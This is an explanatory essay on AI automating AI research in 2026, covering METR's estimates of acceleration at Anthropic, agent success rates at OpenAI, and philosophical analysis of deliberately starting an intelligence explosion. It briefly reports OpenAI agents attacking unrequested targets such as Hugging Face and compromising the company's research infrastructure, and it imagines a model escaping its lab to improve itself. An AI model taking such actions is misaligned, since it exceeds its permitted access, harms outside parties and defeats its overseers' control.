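Anthropic publishes the R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of the company's AI research Claude does. The company bases it on internal records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* The index rates each type of work from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI does everything without human involvement. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By August 2026, Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, but had not reached AL5 in any area, Raj reported in *AI is now building AI*.

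The index measures who does the work, not how much faster the company makes progress. The slowest step can limit the speed of the whole process, which engineers call Amdahl's law. If checking code takes a quarter of the total time and doesn't get faster, no speedup elsewhere can make the whole process more than four times as fast. Anthropic ran into this problem when Claude wrote code faster than people could review it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

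Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several standard economic models to this figure and concluded that the average researcher's output had more than doubled. He assumed the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagreed.

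In a risk report that August, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast (summarised in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate of just below two in a private version of the report and said a higher figure was plausible. METR read the private version and calculated from one of the company's leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

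METR's own investigation, which it published in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, is the most detailed outside evidence so far. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining scores from released and unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, and employee surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees. Since October 2025, the company's scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

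METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but said this figure was very uncertain. After allowing for other sources of error, it estimated that Anthropic was progressing on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

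The estimate has several weaknesses. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. Most of the tasks have answers that are easy to check, so the scores may exaggerate how much the models have improved at other work.

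Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and was about to sell shares to the public, which a story of accelerating progress could help it do.

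Employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal polls on Slack, they said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered quickly and because making one person faster does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and the way it framed its questions.

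### Which parts of research AI can do

OpenAI's agents succeed at some tasks much more often than others. In October 2026, they succeeded without help at 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, 35% of those to launch one, and 25% of those to write code for the systems that run finished models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la …* (2026). OpenAI measured these rates itself, and monitoring a run requires much less initiative than the other two tasks.

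In September, Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that OpenAI's results on real research tasks were flat. OpenAI's later figures show the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubling between March and October, which counts against his claim. The figures are not conclusive, because OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to the agents. If people learn to hand over only the work that AI does well, the success rate rises even if the AI does not improve.

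New ideas have been harder to automate. The OpenAI researchers responsible for the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra said people came up with every idea they considered central. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's programming assistant. One said their main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later stages of training still credited people with all the main ideas. Several complained that the agents lacked research taste, although one had "no confidence" that humans would stay ahead for long.

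Agents also have trouble with whole research projects. Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra's *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (2026) examines four attempts at autonomous research and finds weaknesses in both taste and execution, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Four attempts are too few for a reliable failure rate, but the result fits what OpenAI's researchers say about taste. In tests that AI companies report, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but they seldom succeed at complex debugging.

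AI may already have an advantage over people in smaller decisions. Cunningham and colleagues describe a comparison by Anthropic in which people and Claude each decided how to proceed with AI research. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. This is another of the company's own figures, and choosing the next step in an existing project is easier than choosing which project to pursue.

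An experiment described in a November preprint is closer to the popular picture of a machine rewriting its own mind. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), Jiajun Fan and colleagues gave a 27-billion-parameter model access to its own parameters, practice math problems and a programming workspace. They switched off the usual training tools, so the model had to edit its parameters directly. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves, and nobody has independently repeated the result.

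Each session in that experiment started from the original model, so the gains did not build on one another. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) surveyed work on self-improving systems and found a few that became better at improving themselves under limited conditions, but no proof of reliable acceleration.

### How far an acceleration could go

METR found no evidence that a major bottleneck in software, computing power or data would stop Anthropic's progress over the following 12 months. But its staff changed their minds several times during the investigation and had no confidence in this conclusion. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi says that a naive extrapolation from METR's results puts fully autonomous self-improvement less than a year away, though he accepts that bottlenecks might appear. Such extrapolations can fail, as von Foerster's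 population curve did.

Other forecasts are slower. According to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years* (2026), a September paper by more than 20 researchers mentioned tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Hinton, Bengio and others warned that month that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion, but did not say that it would. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cautions that people may be unable to detect such an explosion in advance or rule it out, and that existing evidence is too poor to forecast the course of automated research.

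Cunningham and colleagues describe a growth spurt as one way an acceleration could be real but limited. AI quickly improves one part of the process, but then another part holds back further progress. Suppose that training a model involves two calculations that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if that calculation no longer needed any computing power, training would be only twice as efficient.

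The acceleration might also be narrow. AI could become superhuman at programming, mathematics and optimising its own training, where a computer can check the results, while improving slowly at work that depends on judgement or messy information from the world. Advances in AI research could then rapidly speed up further advances without producing a machine far more intelligent than people overall. But a narrow system might discover a better way of learning, such as one that needs far fewer examples, which could improve its other abilities.

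A temporary acceleration could still produce a singularity if it lasted long enough. In the model with p = 1.5, intelligence reaches 1.8 times its starting level after half a unit of time and 100 times that level after 1.8 units. If a bottleneck cut p to 0.5 at either point, growth would slow sharply, but the machine would already be somewhat better than its makers at the earlier point and far better at the later one. Nobody knows when such a bottleneck would appear.

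## What it would take to bring about a singularity on purpose

A company could set off an intelligence explosion without meaning to, or it could mean to and succeed only by chance. In either case, humans would have caused a singularity but not created it deliberately. Philosophers of action have tried to work out what doing something on purpose requires beyond causing it.

### Wanting a result and getting it

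Suppose a woman buys a lottery ticket and wins. She wanted to win and bought the ticket on purpose, but she did not win intentionally. Nothing she did made her numbers more likely to come up than anyone else's. A practised basketball player who makes a free throw does so intentionally, although she might have missed. Her skill explains why the ball went in, and she would have thrown harder if the basket had been further away.

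A skilled person can do something intentionally without being certain, or even confident, that they will succeed. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a man who presses hard with his pen, trying to make ten legible carbon copies at once. He doubts that he will manage it, but if he does, he has made the ten copies intentionally. A laboratory could therefore create a singularity deliberately even if it thought it would probably fail.

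Davidson also showed that a wish can cause a result without making it intentional. In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and knows he could do it by letting go. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens, and the man falls. The climber's wish caused the fall, but he never decided to let go. Similarly, laboratory staff who wanted an intelligence explosion might be so excited by the prospect that they neglected security, and a half-finished model could escape and begin improving itself. Their wish would have caused the explosion, but it would still have been an accident.

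People normally judge ability by repeated attempts. The philosopher Anthony Kenny observed that a hopeless darts player may hit the bullseye once and still lack the ability to hit it. A single failure can mislead too, since a good golfer sometimes misses a putt she could have holed. A singularity would probably happen only once, so nobody could judge its makers' ability by counting successes. One would have to ask instead whether their plan explained what happened, for example whether they had predicted which changes would make the machines better designers, and roughly by how much.

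### Luck and side effects

The same distinctions give four ways in which people might bring about a singularity:

| What people aim at and control | Everyday example | Singularity |
|---|---|---|
| They aim at the result and control how it comes about | A practised free throw | A laboratory plans a chain of improving machines, and the chain develops roughly as planned |
| They aim at the result and get it by luck | A lottery win | A laboratory tries designs almost at random, and one starts the chain for reasons nobody suspected |
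| They foresee the result but aim at something else | A lorry driver starts her engine at dawn, knowing that it will wake the street | A company builds an AI researcher to improve its products and accepts that it may start the chain |
| They neither foresee the result nor aim at it | A skier sets off an avalanche | Vinge's researchers adjust some parameters and get a surprise |

It can be hard to tell an aim from a foreseen side effect. Michael Bratman, another philosopher of action, suggested looking at what a person would do if the effect did not occur. If the street slept on, the lorry driver would not rev her engine to wake people. Likewise, if an AI tripled the pace of research and the pace then levelled off, a company that only wanted a tireless research assistant would be content, while one that wanted a singularity would try to find out why the growth had stopped.

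Everyday judgements do not follow this test closely. In 2003 Joshua Knobe told people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who approves a new programme for profit. The chairman knows it will harm the environment and says he does not care. Of those who heard this story, 82% said he harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme would help the environment and the chairman cared just as little, only 23% said he helped it intentionally. People might therefore call a singularity deliberate if it was disastrous but lucky if it was beneficial, even if the company's state of mind was the same. It is clearer to use "knowingly" for someone who brings about a singularity they merely foresee, and "deliberately" for someone who aims at it.

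### Intending what nobody can foresee

People often intend results they can describe only in outline, so they could intend to create a superintelligence even though nobody can predict in detail what it would be like. IBM's engineers intended Deep Blue to beat Garry Kasparov without knowing which moves it would play. They needed a description of success, which was winning the match, and a method that made success more likely.

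A laboratory can try to build a machine that designs better machines, which do the same in turn. It can measure its progress toward that goal even though it cannot foresee the designs.

People can cause an event deliberately without intending everything about it. In March 1954, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. They expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. They set off the explosion deliberately but didn't intend it to be that large. In the same way, people might start an intelligence explosion on purpose without choosing how far it went or what the resulting machines did.

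### Starting a chain reaction

A nuclear chain reaction also shows how little of a process people have to design in order to start it deliberately. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining one that humans had made, in a pile of graphite and uranium. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If each generation of splits causes k times as many in the next, then after n generations the number of splits has changed by a factor of

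kⁿ

Fermi's pile reached a k of about 1.0006. At that value the reaction doubles every 1,155 generations, since 1.0006¹¹⁵⁵ ≈ 2. At 0.9994 it would halve just as quickly and die out.

The team could start the reaction on purpose and keep it under control without designing the individual splits or knowing which atoms would split next. It was enough to know the condition for growth and have a way to stop the reaction. They had measured the neutrons as they added each layer of the pile, and they used the measurements to predict the layer at which the reaction would sustain itself. They also had rods of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to slow or stop the reaction.

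An intelligence explosion would have a threshold too, and the rough estimates by Cunningham and colleagues fall on both sides of it. A laboratory that pressed ahead on this evidence would be like a physicist who keeps adding uranium to a pile without knowing k. If the reaction began to grow on its own, he would have caused it, perhaps knowingly, but he would not have chosen when it started or how fast it grew.

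Better measurements would help, though probably less than they helped Fermi. Every split in a uranium pile is the same kind of event, so measuring the reaction now is a good guide to how it will behave later. But each new generation of machines might use different methods from the last, and the strength of the feedback could change as a result.

### Who the maker is

Suppose humans build a machine, which builds a second, and so on until the tenth is a superintelligence. Whether humans made the tenth depends partly on what the machines in between contributed.

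Programmers usually write in a language that people can read, and a compiler translates it into instructions for the processor. The programmers still count as the program's makers because they decide what it is for. Parents who raise a composer, by contrast, did not write her symphonies. Machines that help build later machines are more like compilers if people set each new machine's goal, examine the result and decide whether to build another. If the first machine chooses what the second should be for, people are more like the parents.

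The phrase "recursive self-improvement" covers both arrangements. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies it to everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it. The Bulgarian news article *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control") uses it only for a system that designs and develops its successor without human involvement. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that AI agents did 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday in its research organisation. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue, so OpenAI was still the maker, using the agents as tools.

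In law, a free and informed choice by one person can relieve an earlier person of responsibility for the result, as H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré explained in *Causation in the Law* (1959). For example, a gardener who leaves a ladder outside has not committed burglary if a thief uses it to break into the house. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine's choices could be free in this sense. If they could, humans might count as the makers of only the first machine, though they would still have started the process that followed.

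The claim that humans cannot create a singularity can therefore mean two things. It may mean that humans cannot design a superintelligence themselves, which may well be true but is no objection to Good, who left the later designing to machines. It may instead mean that humans cannot knowingly start a chain that ends in superintelligence. This would be a serious objection, but it would be false if the builders of the first machine knew what they were starting and the chain succeeded. A defender of the incapacity argument has to show that people cannot build a suitable first machine or that the chain would stall, regardless of who deserves credit for the later machines.

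### Capacity and what can block it

Chalmers allows for three defeaters: disaster, disinclination and active prevention. These stop people from using a capacity but do not take it away. A woman who can swim still has that ability when a storm has closed the pool, when she does not feel like swimming or when a guard bars the way.

He divides such defeaters into motivational ones, where someone is not motivated enough, and situational ones, where circumstances are unfavourable. The same event can be classed differently depending on whose capacity is in question. A ban is situational for a laboratory that wants to continue, but closer to motivational for a humanity that agrees on it.

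Chalmers counts an obstacle to a singularity as a defeater only if it stops an existing capacity from being used. If he counted every obstacle, his conclusion would amount to little more than the claim that superintelligence will come unless something stops it. If every method of training ran into a ceiling just above human ability, for example, the capacity to go further would not exist, and his argument would fail.

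People might also be able to start an intelligence explosion but not control it. OpenAI wrote in September that it did not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement with aligned systems, meaning systems that act as people intend. People who could not control an intelligence explosion would have a good reason not to start one. Their disinclination would then come partly from a real incapacity, though not the one the incapacity argument alleges.

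### What AI companies said they were aiming at

In October 2025, Sam Altman publicly said that OpenAI aimed to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher", able to handle entire research projects on its own, by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). In September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached the first goal, and set March 2028 as the date for the second.

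OpenAI describes the automated researcher as working under human supervision. Fortune (2026) adds that the system could set its own research questions, a job people at OpenAI still did in 2026. If it did, calling it a tool would be harder to defend.

An automated AI researcher is the sort of machine Good's argument requires, but trying to build one is not the same as trying to start an intelligence explosion. OpenAI calls progress toward aligned recursive self-improvement important for its mission, but in the same post it denies that a rapid version "is necessarily an outcome we should pursue". One goal in OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, also from September, is to find ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went further and argued for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes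 relative to people", although it also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. A machine as far above people as people are above mice would be hard to reconcile with any strict limit of this kind.

Anthropic's stated position is more cautious still. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry and that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also argued that AI development is not like a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what the builders choose to do.

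If Amodei is right about that, a skilled and careful laboratory could have the kind of control that a free-throw shooter has and a lottery winner lacks. But as Amodei stresses, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, an online hub for AI development, which shows that the developers were not in full control of what they had already built.

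Taken at face value, OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements suggest that an intelligence explosion would be a foreseen side effect of their work rather than its goal. Both want the benefits of AI that does research, and they continue to develop it while trying to slow or limit any intelligence explosion it might set off. After so many public warnings, neither could claim that it hadn't considered this possibility. But the statements are imperfect evidence of their intentions, because companies may describe their aims in whatever way suits regulators and investors.

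### Slowing down without stopping

Many of the people doing this work have asked for help in slowing it. Clark describes the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, in which about 1,337 employees of AI companies, including chief scientists and founders, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes one signatory, Dean Ball, who had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than the current one.

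Amodei likewise says that pacing does not mean halting training. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on common limits, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Altman supported the idea, but according to Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat*, he had told his staff that he worried competitors would not coordinate. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

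OpenAI had by then tried a partial pause. After discovering on July 20 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. On August 7 it tightened the rules for Astra because the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the training work OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall, so the restriction mostly moved the work to other models.

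According to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, OpenAI and Anthropic also kept releasing frontier models and said they meant to moderate the pace of development, not stop it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November.

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. He said in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* that no safety incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve future ones, although he recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry.

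The mathematician Olle Häggström found the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that an intelligence explosion might need six more generations of Claude. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to about 12 to 18 months. The longer waits would give people more time to notice a problem, but they would not stop each generation from leading to the next.

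A ban would be active prevention in Chalmers's sense. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI in the United States. Governments showed little sign of agreeing to anything so strict. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected even a slowdown, and China's Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Amodei considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

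These events show much more about what people want than about what they can do. OpenAI's target of March 2028 does not prove that it can build an automated researcher by then, and a company's decision to pause does not prove that it would have succeeded had it continued. Amodei said in November that AI could not yet build its successors without human intervention and understanding, but might be able to "in the near future".

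Pauses also make the evidence harder to interpret. If OpenAI has no automated researcher in March 2028, the task may have been too difficult, or the company may have slowed down on purpose. Missing the date would be evidence that the task was too difficult only to the extent that OpenAI had kept trying.
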